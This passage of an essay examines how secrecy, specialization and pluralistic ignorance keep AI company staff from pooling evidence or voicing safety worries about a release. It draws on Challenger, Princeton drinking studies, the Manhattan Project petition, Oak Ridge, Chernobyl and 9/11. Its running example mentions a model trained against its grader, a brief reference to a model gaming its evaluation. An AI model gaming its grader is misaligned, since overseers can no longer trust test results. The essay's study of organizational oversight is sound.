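NASA had tried to guard against this. Before each launch, the engineers responsible for each part had to defend their work to reviewers whose job was to find flaws in it. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers could challenge only what the engineers showed them. The booster team had looked at each case of damage separately, found a local cause and judged the risk acceptable. The reviewers received that judgement, with numbers to support it. In the story of the four employees, the manager who reads "passed" is in much the same position.

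The evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites held a telephone conference about the cold weather forecast. The contractor's engineers recommended against launching. Their managers muted the line, overruled them and returned to recommend launching. People at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at those sites had been expecting NASA to call off the launch. Some participants had information that might have changed the outcome but kept quiet, out of deference to authority or because they thought they knew too little about the boosters.

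Before the Challenger accident, the booster team had all the data it needed to convince NASA of the danger, but nobody had put the numbers on one chart. Several engineers later said they had lacked that data. After the accident, two investigators who weren't engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the previous launches and found a conclusive connection.

Structural secrecy explains the years before the launch better than it explains the final night, when the contractor's managers already knew their engineers were worried. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and the managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff.

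NASA's later history suggests that openness does not always solve the problem. After Challenger, the agency set up a new safety office, started tracking faults over time and let engineers take part in every stage of the launch reviews. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after foam damaged the wing during launch. Videos of the impact circulated widely inside NASA, and staff had 16 days before the shuttle was due to return. Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006) recounts how people who were only marginally involved had information but didn't feel able to speak up. Managers turned down engineers' attempts to get satellite images of the damage, partly because the engineers had gone through the wrong channels. The reforms did not fully test whether openness works, however, because NASA's safety offices still depended for money on the activities they were supposed to oversee, and later budget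 cuts reduced their staff.

### Security rules or sheer size?

Size and specialization can hide a danger even without security rules. Security rules can also hide one, as at Oak Ridge and Chernobyl, where official secrecy kept workers from learning about hazards they were handling. A large AI company has all three, and there is no public measurement of how much each contributes.

In Halpern and Moses's theory, distributed knowledge and common knowledge are equivalent if all the processors in a system work from a single shared memory. A company with no access rules is still not such a system, because people can't read everything they are allowed to read. If the company in the story of the four employees dropped its rules, the training engineer could tell the tester about the grader, but he would have no reason to, because he hasn't heard about her odd runs. She could search his team's files,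 but would think to only if she already suspected the training, and the manager would still be reading a one-word summary.

Security rules matter more once someone has a suspicion. In an open company, a tester who wonders about the grader can ask and may have an answer within minutes. In a compartmentalized company, someone must first decide whether she needs to know, and that person may not see why she is asking. So it seems likely that size and specialization account for most of the clues that nobody connects, while security rules account for more of the suspicions that nobody can check.

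The main obstacle differs from one project to another. For the projects in OpenAI's shared code, it was probably the amount of material and the expertise needed to understand it. But people outside the o1 tent couldn't have looked at that project, however much time and skill they had. At a small company like Conjecture, where staff could otherwise ask each other, the secrecy policy probably causes most of the fragmentation.

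AI tools may change this balance too. An AI agent that can help a thief search OpenAI's shared code can also help a worried employee search it. As these tools improve, employees should miss less because of the volume of material. Access rules would then explain more of what they still miss, because an assistant that respects those rules can search only what its user is allowed to see.

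## Why might worried employees not learn that others are worried?

In the second version of the story about the four employees, each wanted to delay the release but didn't know that the others did too. This was pluralistic ignorance, which can arise even when people are allowed to ask each other what they think.

### Students who thought they were the odd ones out

In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of how Princeton students felt about drinking on campus. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999) describes the first, in which students rated how comfortable they were with other students' drinking habits, and then how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, they rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average student. That can't be true of the whole group, so the students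 were misjudging each other. They also overestimated how similar other students' views were.

The order of the questions or the vagueness of "the average student" might have produced this gap. In the second study, Prentice and Miller reversed the order for half the students and asked about friends instead, and the gap remained.

The gap between people's own views and the views they attribute to others can be small. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, asked new Princeton students to rate their own comfort with drinking, and the average student's, on a scale from 1 to 11. The 143 students they followed rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average and the average student's at 7.76. Other groups have misjudged their peers by much more. In a 1972 survey, 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed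 that most white people in their area did.

The third study followed second-year students from September to December. The men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm. The women's attitudes didn't, and Wardwell reports that the women came to feel more alienated. If employees react as the men did, a false impression that everyone is calm could make them calmer over a few months, even if they learn nothing new about the model.

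The fourth study is the closest to a workplace dispute. Princeton had banned beer kegs, and students thought that other students disliked the ban more than they did. Those who felt that their views differed from other students' offered less help with a protest, measured by the signatures they would collect and the hours they would give. But this is only a correlation, and students who minded the ban less had less reason to protest anyway.

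An earlier experiment by Miller and Cathy McFarland, which Wardwell also describes, suggests how such mistakes arise. Groups of three to eight students read an almost incomprehensible article. The experimenter told some groups that they could come to her for help, but nobody did. Students in these groups thought they had understood the article less well than the others in their group. This belief was much weaker in groups that weren't offered help. It seems that when students could have asked for help and didn't, each attributed their own silence to embarrassment but assumed the others were silent because they had understood.

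*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) distinguishes two settings in which people misjudge a group. In a large group, they can't observe everyone, so they go by the most visible members, who may be atypical. For example, prison guards with the most hardline views tended to see themselves as spokesmen for the rest. In a small group, people can observe everyone, but everyone is hiding some unease. They also tend to overestimate how much of their own unease shows, so they believe they look more worried than the others.

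An employee in a compartmentalized company is in both settings at once. She sees her own teammates every day, and they appear calm. Outside her team, she mostly sees the executives and enthusiasts who speak at company meetings.

### Waiting for each other

Being wrong about colleagues matters more because worried employees are often unwilling to object alone. Their reluctance is reasonable, since a company can ignore or dismiss one objector more easily than fifty. In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) calls a situation like this a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part only if others do too.

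If two people will each act only if the other does, each has to receive the message and know that the other received it, so acting together depends on common knowledge. Chwe illustrates this by comparing an email that copies people openly with one that copies them blind. The recipients read the same words either way, but they can see who else received the email only if everyone was copied openly.

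He also gives an example from Egypt, where people rioted in 1977 when the government tried to raise the price of bread. The government then gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly mixed in cheaper flour. Anyone could notice that their own loaf had shrunk, but they couldn't be sure how many others had noticed.

The muddy children puzzle, a standard example in logic, shows how a public statement can change what people do even if everyone already knows it is true. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so each knows that at least one of them is muddy. Their father asks them to say, at the same moment, whether they know if they are muddy. Neither does, and their answers will stay the same however many times he repeats the question.

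Now suppose the father first announces, "At least one of you is muddy." He asks his question, and again neither child knows. But Alice can now reason that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was the muddy one. Bob didn't know, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks a second time, both say yes.

Both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy. From their father's announcement, Alice learned that Bob knew this too, which she couldn't have been sure of before because her own forehead might have been clean. Bob's silence then became evidence that her forehead was muddy. If their father had whispered the same sentence to each child separately, Alice would not have known that Bob had heard it, so she could not have learned anything from his silence.

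Reluctance to speak can also be a free-rider problem, which Chwe distinguishes from a coordination problem. In a free-rider problem, each person would rather leave the effort to others, however many take part. An engineer who hopes someone else will object, and would keep quiet even if fifty colleagues did, needs a different incentive to speak. Telling him how many colleagues agree with him may even make him feel less needed.

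### One hundred employees

In a hypothetical company of 100 employees, 60 are worried about a release. Each of the 60 would say so publicly if they were sure that at least 30 others would too. There are more than enough of them to meet that condition, but the company has divided its staff into ten compartments of ten people, and nobody discusses the release outside their own compartment.

Even if everyone is completely candid within their compartment, a worried employee can find at most nine allies, and on average she will find about five. Nine is still far short of 30, so all 60 stay silent.

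If the company publishes the count, each of the 60 worried employees learns that 59 others are worried too. She also knows that the others have seen the number and know she has seen it. If they all know roughly how much support the others need before speaking, each can reasonably expect the rest to speak.

Telling each worried employee the count privately does less than posting it on the wall, where they can watch each other read it. Suppose a trusted colleague visits the 60 one by one and tells each that 60 employees are worried. Each now has the right number, but as far as she knows, the other 59 have still heard of at most nine allies, and people with nine allies keep quiet. So she keeps quiet too. It would help if the colleague added that he was telling everyone the same thing, but she would have to trust him about that and trust that the others believed him.

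Even a published count does not guarantee that anyone will speak. If each of the 60 expects the others to stay silent, staying silent is still the sensible choice, and their silence will confirm what they expected. Publishing the count makes it possible for them to expect others to speak, and a proposal to sign something on a particular day would make that expectation more likely. Some people may also doubt the number. Miller points out that accepting such figures means overriding what one has seen of other people, and this employee has mostly seen colleagues who appear calm.

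The example assumes that all 60 are equally cautious, but compartments also matter if some are bolder. Suppose 10 will speak regardless, 20 will speak once they hear 10 others, and 30 will speak once they hear 30. In an open company, the first 10 bring in the next 20, and those 30 bring in the rest. Now spread these people evenly over the ten compartments, so that each has one bold employee whom only nine colleagues can hear. The two in each compartment who need to hear ten others hear only one, so they stay silent, and so do the three who need to hear 30. Management might know of ten complaints while each person who complained thinks theirs is the only one.

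Some evidence from outside companies suggests that publicity matters in this way. Chwe describes a field study by Eric Arias of a radio soap opera about violence against women. The soap opera had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it on a CD player at home, but it did affect villagers who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The programme was the same, although people who hear something in public may also talk about it more afterwards.

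Schroeder and Prentice tested what happens when people learn about their mistake together. New students attended a discussion of about 20 minutes with their residential group. Some groups heard about the earlier findings and talked about why students misjudge each other, while others talked about making responsible decisions as individuals. Four to six months later, students whose groups had discussed the misjudgments reported having 3.1 drinks a week, compared with 5.1 for the others.

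That difference is large, but it barely reached statistical significance and relies on students' reports of their own drinking. In both groups, students' estimates of the average student's comfort moved closer to their own comfort by about the same amount, so the discussion doesn't seem to have worked by correcting those estimates. Schroeder and Prentice think the discussion made the drinking norm feel less binding. Kypri and MacLennan, in *Commentary on Melson et al. (2011)*, judge that pluralistic ignorance is "probably real" but that its relation to drinking remains an open question. A student can also drink less without waiting for anyone else, so this experiment doesn't test whether people will object together.

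### How secrecy changes the meaning of silence

People at Princeton misjudged each other even though they had no security rules. A company's access rules add to the problem, most obviously by blocking conversations in which two people might discover that they agree.

Compartmentalization rules also change what an employee can learn from a colleague's silence. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the training engineer shares her worry, and a 60% chance that he would mention it if he did. If employees can talk freely and he says nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 29%. But if a rule would keep him quiet whatever he thought, her estimate should stay at 50%, because he may be unworried, may never have seen the evidence, or may just be obeying the rule.

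A strict rule against speaking, if everyone knows about it, might help by replacing a false belief that others are calm with uncertainty. Miller stresses that people in pluralistic ignorance are confident in their mistaken beliefs, and someone who knows that her colleagues aren't allowed to speak has less reason to be confident. The students with the incomprehensible article misread each other less when nobody had offered them help. But in the company of 100, uncertainty is enough to keep people silent, because each will speak only if sure of the others.

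Most rules are also less strict than that. The training engineer isn't allowed to discuss the grader with the tester, but he can take a concern to his lead. The tester knows this and sees no sign that he has, so his silence looks like a choice, as the students' silence did in the groups where they could have asked for help. If he had gone to his lead, the tester probably wouldn't have found out.

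Secrecy also gives people a reason to assume that someone else has information that would resolve their concerns. An employee outside OpenAI's o1 tent who was uneasy about the model would have seen capable colleagues inside it carrying on with their work, and might reasonably have thought they had reassuring test results. Sometimes they do, but people inside a compartment can make the same assumption about the executives above them, who may have seen only a summary.

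To find out whether a colleague shares a specific worry, an employee has to say what it is, and that can look like a breach of confidentiality. If she asks, "Are you worried about how we trained against the grader?", she reveals that the company did this, and a colleague who isn't cleared to know may have to report her. A vaguer question is safer but easier to misunderstand. Two people who would both like to talk may each wait for the other to take the risk.

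Publishing a count of worried employees would not remove the fear of being rebuked for voicing concerns. Miller notes that learning that most people agree with you may lower your estimate of how many would rebuke you without lowering the chance that someone will. The prospect of a single rebuke from the security team or her manager may be enough to keep an employee quiet.

### The fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He drew on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

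Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly because people who hear it know that everyone else knows too. They can then leave without embarrassment, even though most alarms are false and smoke from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire. He expected no event to have this effect for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), so people waiting until it was clearly acceptable to worry would wait too long.

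Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, disputed much of this. She pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In her view, societies usually respond to dangers without such an alarm, as evidence builds and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early.

The useful part of the argument for a company is that a signal can get people to act without adding any evidence about the danger, and the published count of 60 is such a signal. The smoke experiment is weaker support for the claim that AI company staff are in this position, because its subjects had only a few minutes to decide, whereas employees have months and know each other. People who hear a fire alarm also know that leaving the building is acceptable, but nobody can promise an employee that objecting will be. Yudkowsky's pessimism was about the world as a whole, where nobody is in charge of installing an alarm,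 while a company does have someone in charge of that.

### Lunch, group chats and small teams

Access rules probably hide specific worries much more than general ones. An employee can say "I think we're moving too fast" without revealing a secret, and staff at AI companies signed letters about their concerns in 2026. Colleagues may know who is uneasy about AI but not who wants to delay a particular release.

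Employees may already know that their colleagues worry about AI in general, which is a real limit on the argument, but this is a poor substitute for knowing their specific concerns. Sixty people who are uneasy about AI may have sixty different things in mind, and a manager who hears only that they are uneasy doesn't know which test to repeat. A colleague who has worried for years and still comes to work also seems to have accepted the situation, so his general worry is little evidence of whether he would object this time.

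Employees who speak candidly within their compartment also get a sample of opinion across the company. If six of the ten people in one team are worried, the team's members might guess that about 60 of the 100 employees are. This weakens the example, which requires each employee to be sure. But teams on different projects see different evidence, so one team's views may not represent the rest. Its members would also still have to guess what other teams had concluded from their own samples.

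Staff may also learn of each other's concerns through friends, since they have lunch together, belong to group chats and know people at rival companies. How much this helps depends partly on whether their friends know each other. Chwe shows this with four people who will each act only if at least three of them do. When they are arranged in a square, each talks to the two neighbours but not to the person opposite. Ana learns that her neighbours, Ben and Dina, are both willing, which makes three. But Ben doesn't talk to Dina, and for all Ana knows, the other person he talks to is unwilling. In that case Ben would know of only one ally and wouldn't act. All four are in Ana's position, so nobody acts.

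If Ana, Ben and Dina all talk to each other instead, and the fourth person talks to only one of them, there are still four friendships. But each of the three now knows that the other two have found enough allies, so those three act. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) suggests that people rely on links like these in place of full common knowledge. A group chat that crosses compartments could therefore do more to help employees act together than separate lunches would. A friend at a rival company can confirm that other people are uneasy, but can't sign an objection at the employee's own company.

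Evidence from the US civil rights movement also supports this. Volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign in Mississippi were more likely to take part if they had a close tie to another potential participant, but a weaker tie was not associated with taking part. The effect of close ties disappeared once researchers accounted for membership of organizations, but Chwe thinks close ties and membership may both indicate that someone belongs to a group whose members know that the others want to take part.

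People can misjudge what even their friends think. A 2017 study of 108 students by Kenney and colleagues, summarized in *Using social network analysis to examine alcohol use among adults*, found that students judged their friends' drinking accurately but overestimated that of other people in their residence hall. However, the students in Prentice and Miller's study misjudged how their friends felt about drinking. A friend's behavior is easier to see than his private thoughts about it, so engineers may not notice that a friend is worried if he keeps working.

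Small compartments may even make it easier to speak candidly. Ten people who work together every day and are allowed to discuss the same secrets can learn whom to trust, and each can see what the others know. If the worried employees in the example needed only three allies instead of 30, most compartments would have enough. Half a dozen testers could together refuse to approve a result. Compartments hinder objections most when they need support from more people than one compartment holds, as with a demand to delay a release that the whole company is working towards.

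## What happened in earlier secret programmes?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, is probably the best-documented programme ever run under strict need-to-know rules. Its history includes cases where evidence was split among staff and cases where staff did not share their worries with each other. The general who enforced the rules also gave a serious defence of them.

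### Groves's rule and its price

General Leslie Groves applied the need-to-know principle to almost everything his staff did, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The project put people in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. It split factory blueprints so that nobody could easily tell what a whole plant was for, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one uranium plant got a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

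Groves later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it made staff more efficient, because people who knew only their own part of the work would get on with it instead of satisfying their curiosity. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the bomb they were funding, and their leaders learned of it only in 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year.

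Many of the scientists thought the rules slowed them down. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, told a congressional committee after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said nobody had realized in time that the project could produce enough of the explosive form of uranium, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Another physicist, Edward Condon, decided after a month at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, that he would be more useful elsewhere. British officials found that the Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse for withholding information from them. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who also worked in Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said the project had lost talent and time because of it.

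Szilard's eighteen months is one critic's estimate and can't be tested, but a smaller case at Los Alamos is easier to assess. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman describes a group of young Army engineers who ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, then got special permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. They started working at night without supervision and invented better methods.

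Feynman credits the group's improvement entirely to the explanation, but he had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising the group, and the group had begun running several problems through the machines at once. Still, the engineers came up with several of the improvements. Groves's argument about efficiency works best for people who only need to follow instructions.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

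The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form. Senior staff there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb would work, and the people below them knew neither. The Army wanted all information about the bomb to stay at Los Alamos.

Los Alamos staff discovered by chance that workers at Oak Ridge didn't know the uranium they were purifying could explode. Oak Ridge kept making mistakes when it measured how much explosive uranium its samples contained, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what was wrong. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and were shocked when he asked whether it would explode. According to Feynman, the Army took their alarm as proof that it should never have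 let them have any information.

The Army had considered the risk. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. But it didn't know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and that slow neutrons do this much more effectively. In water, perhaps a hundredth as much uranium could start a reaction that would kill people nearby.

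This was a nearly pure case of split evidence. Staff at Oak Ridge knew where the containers were, staff at Los Alamos knew about slow neutrons, and the Army was relying on a calculation that left slow neutrons out. The Army had deliberately kept the two sites from sharing what they knew, whereas the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA did not require anyone to forbid anything. Workers at Oak Ridge could not have raised the alarm either, because nobody had given them a reason to worry.

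Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much uranium could safely be stored together, and sent Feynman to explain the results. Feynman found that things were worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room but missed many more on the other side of the same wall.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the plant's staff what to do without telling them how neutrons worked. Feynman objected that people couldn't follow safety rules they didn't understand. He added, using a line Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

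Some of the precautions were simple, such as spacing out the boxes and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. But once the engineers understood the reasons, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. The physics they needed was basic knowledge at Los Alamos, and none of it required knowing how to build a bomb.

Feynman told this story decades later, and he is its hero, so details such as the five minutes may have become more dramatic with retelling. The physics is sound, though, and it explains why intelligent people on both sides could miss the danger. They found it only because of a measurement problem, and the colonel could not easily overrule the laboratory. Without either circumstance, the plant might have kept its rule until someone died.

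### The petition and the poll

By the spring of 1945, the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work, and its scientists had time to think about how the government would use the bomb. Germany surrendered in May, which removed the reason many of them had for building it. They knew what they had made, but they had difficulty finding out how many of their colleagues shared their doubts and making that known.

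Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked the president not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The final version, dated July 17, carries 70 signatures, including Szilard's. An earlier draft opposed any use at all. According to the Nuclear Museum, a history website, a version that circulated at Oak Ridge collected 67 signatures.

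Szilard doubted that the petition would change the decision. In a July 4 letter to colleagues, he wrote that it would still matter if many scientists went "clearly and unmistakably on record", and he asked that every member of each group have a chance to sign. The petition resembles the published count of worried employees, except that it also gives the signers' names.

The response to the petition varied by site. The physicist Eugene Wigner took it to Oak Ridge, where it spread quickly until the military stopped it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Officials argued that the petition was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. They had a point, and the same problem arises at an AI company, where asking a colleague about a secret training method can reveal that the method exists. Compartmentalization had already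 reduced the number of possible signers, because many people on the project didn't know they were building a bomb.

The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos. In *Seven Hours of Reminiscences* (1983), Edward Teller recalls that Szilard sent him a copy to sign and pass around. Teller was inclined to sign, but first went to Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions and that wise leaders in Washington would make the right choice. Teller felt relieved that he didn't have to act. He learned years later that Oppenheimer, shortly before their conversation, had used his own scientific standing to argue for immediate use of the bomb.

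Teller then wrote to Szilard that he had decided to do nothing. He left out his conversation with Oppenheimer because he didn't feel free to repeat Oppenheimer's opinions, and because censors read the mail at Los Alamos and he expected Oppenheimer to see the letter. So Szilard could not tell from the letter that the director had spoken against the petition. One Los Alamos chemist, Lilli Hornig, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but she believed the military had already made up its mind. No one can know how many others would have signed.

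Teller may be remembering his younger self too generously when he says Oppenheimer talked him out of signing. His letter doesn't read that way. In it he argued that nobody could outlaw a single weapon, and that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. Teller had also testified against Oppenheimer at a security hearing in 1954. But even if his account is entirely right, it shows deference more clearly than compartmentalization, because no rule had stopped him from showing the petition to a colleague before he showed it to the director.

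The government's own advisers also had unequal access to information. In June 1945 a panel of four scientists recommended using the bomb without a prior demonstration. According to Teller, only Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi knew how the bomb worked and its likely effects. The other two, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, preferred a demonstration but lacked technical information relevant to whether one was possible. They eventually went along with the recommendation. Teller was not on the panel, so his account is secondhand, but it shows how someone with less of the evidence can end up deferring to someone with more.

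Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy. Groves held it until August, then sent it to the secretary of war's office. An assistant there filed it as "Secret", and neither the secretary nor President Truman received it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

General Groves was also looking for ways to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces his letter to Winston Churchill's science adviser, written the same day Szilard wrote to his colleagues. Groves never found anything he could use. Officials later made lists of the signers, marking each as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noting when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who put Szilard's petition online, infers that officials wanted the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. Few signers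 continued in weapons work after the war, although some wouldn't have wanted to.

In the same month, Compton had Farrington Daniels, a colleague at the Chicago laboratory, poll its scientists on what to do with the bomb. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he could have asked.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
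|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would bring surrender soonest with the fewest American losses | 23 | 15% |
| Stage a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Stage an experiment in the United States with Japanese observers, then offer the same chance | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it in public, but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
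| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

About 85% of the voters wanted something other than immediate full use of the bomb. But 61% chose one of the first two options, both of which allowed some military use in Japan. The phrase "military demonstration" was also ambiguous, since one voter might have pictured a demonstration on an empty island and another one on a naval base. The poll therefore shows widespread reservations about the bomb, but it does not show majority support for the petition.

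We can learn more about unshared worry from how Daniels ran the poll than from its results. Section chiefs showed the questions to people one at a time, each voter put a number in an envelope, and Daniels had every copy of the questions returned and destroyed. He sent the count to Compton, who learned how many of his staff wanted a demonstration, but the procedure gave the staff no way to find out. The results first appeared in print in February 1948, according to Boing Boing's *The Manhattan Project Poll on the Use of Atomic Weapons, July 1945* (2008). Nobody asked the voters what they thought their colleagues believed, so we can't tell from the poll whether they misjudged each other.

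### A resignation with a cover story

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In March 1944, he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Late that year it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

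In *Rotblat Account*, which reprints parts of a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalls that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat could easily disprove much of it, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

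Rotblat's resignation is the clearest case of unshared worry in the project's history. When someone keeps quiet, colleagues can wonder whether a rule is the reason, but Rotblat's colleagues had an explanation for his departure that seemed complete, so they had no reason to wonder. Anyone who privately shared his doubts lost the chance to learn that one physicist had found them serious enough to resign over.

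Knowing the real reason for Rotblat's departure might not have persuaded many people, however. Colleagues had talked about how the bomb would be used, as he said in an interview published by the National Security Archive, so they knew that some others were uneasy. He asked several of them, before and after he left, why they had stayed. The most common answer was that they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that even these people were a minority and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

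### Open discussion behind a fence

Los Alamos was an exception to Groves's rule. Its scientists expected that unforeseen problems would arise once the work was well under way, and that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve them together. According to the official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), they considered free communication within the laboratory "indispensable". The Army usually protected secrets by dividing them up, so an isolated site was a compromise. The scientists could talk to each other but had few chances to talk to anyone else.

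Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists from different groups discussed their work. The Nuclear Museum notes that this openness stayed "inside the fence" and extended only to the upper ranks of scientists. The young engineers who ran the punch-card machines also worked inside the fence, but nobody had told them anything about the project.

The colloquium is good evidence that a secret programme can let people pool technical knowledge and challenge each other's calculations, but much weaker evidence that they will share their worries about whether the work should be done. Los Alamos had the freest discussion in the project, yet the petition didn't circulate there and Rotblat had to hide his reasons for leaving. In a 1982 interview listed by the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Robert Wilson recalled that Oppenheimer had been unwilling to discuss the moral implications of the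 bomb with him.

The openness may also have helped spies. The National Counterintelligence Center judges that the Soviet Union got its most useful information from Los Alamos, where its sources included the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass. American counterintelligence learned of this only after the war. It caught Soviet sources at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories during the war, though some had already passed on a good deal of information.

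The colloquium doesn't deserve all the blame for this. Fuchs was a theoretical physicist working on the bomb, so he needed to know much of what he gave away, and even Groves's strictest rule would have let him know it. Los Alamos also held the most valuable secrets, but its fence did not stop Fuchs, a trusted insider, from driving some of them out to Santa Fe.

### Soviet reactors

The most authoritative review of the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl is INSAG-7, a reassessment published in 1992 by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its account is more careful than the common claim that secrecy caused the disaster.

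Two earlier events at reactors of the same type had given warning. In 1975, a reactor near Leningrad damaged part of its fuel while operators were raising its power after a shutdown, which showed how hard this type was to control in some conditions. In 1983, tests at a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania revealed a flaw in the control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to slow the reaction. In this design, a section of graphite at the end of each rod pushed water out of the way before the absorbing part arrived. If most of the rods had been fully raised, an emergency shutdown, which lowered them all at once, could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the reactor.

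INSAG-7 found that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, and attributed this to poor communication between the organizations that ran the plants. A Soviet ministry responsible for nuclear weapons ran Leningrad, and the ordinary energy ministry ran Chernobyl. So both secrecy and bureaucracy separated the plants, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the poor communication.

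The reactor's chief designer told the other plants about the Ignalina finding and said he would change the design, but he didn't. The plants' operating instructions never included the precautions he recommended. People apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. This was partly a failure to act on a warning that several organizations already had.

Chernobyl's operators had instructions to keep a minimum number of control rods, or the equivalent, inside the reactor. They understood this as a way to keep the power evenly distributed. Nobody had explained that with too few rods inside, the shutdown system itself became dangerous. On the night of the explosion they let the number fall far below the minimum, and the power surged when they pressed the emergency button. Feynman's warning to the colonel applies almost exactly, since the operators knew a safety rule but not the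 reason for it, and treated it as less important than it was.

The advisory group's first report, in 1986, relied on accounts from Soviet officials and put most of the blame on the operators. INSAG-7 shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design, but still faulted the operators for running it in conditions the test plan didn't allow. It also blamed a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. The poor exchange of safety information between operators and designers was only one of the contributing causes it listed.

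Chernobyl is therefore only partly a case of split evidence. Telling the operators about the rods might have prevented the explosion, but fixing the rods would have been better, and the people who could fix them already knew about the problem.

### After September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to the best-known official criticism of need-to-know. The national commission that investigated them reported in 2004 that US agencies had held relevant information without putting it together. Early in 2000, for example, the CIA knew that one future hijacker had a US visa, and it soon learned that another had flown to Los Angeles. It did not get either man onto a watchlist until late August 2001. When an FBI agent investigating an earlier al-Qaeda bombing asked to join the search for one of them, an analyst told him that the rules on sharing intelligence forbade it. The commission concluded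 that those involved had misunderstood the rules.

The commission objected to need-to-know mainly because it requires someone to decide in advance who will need a piece of information. People also risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The commission wanted to replace "need to know" with "need to share", though it did not say that better sharing would have stopped the attacks.

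Its proposal was more cautious than the slogan suggested. Agencies would leave details about sources out of their reports so that many people could read them. Readers could ask for more if they needed it, and the system would record who had looked at what. This system would have helped the tester in the story of the four employees.

Agencies put large collections of documents on shared networks. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables and several hundred thousand military reports from one such network and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in 2010. The State Department then disconnected its cable database from that network. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of files from the National Security Agency. In 2023 investigators traced classified documents on the chat service Discord to Jack Teixeira, a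 21-year-old in the Air National Guard.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of compartments. Most of the hundreds of thousands of people who could read those networks were trustworthy, but giving so many people access made it more likely that one of them would leak. Computers also let that person take far more than Fuchs could have carried in his car.

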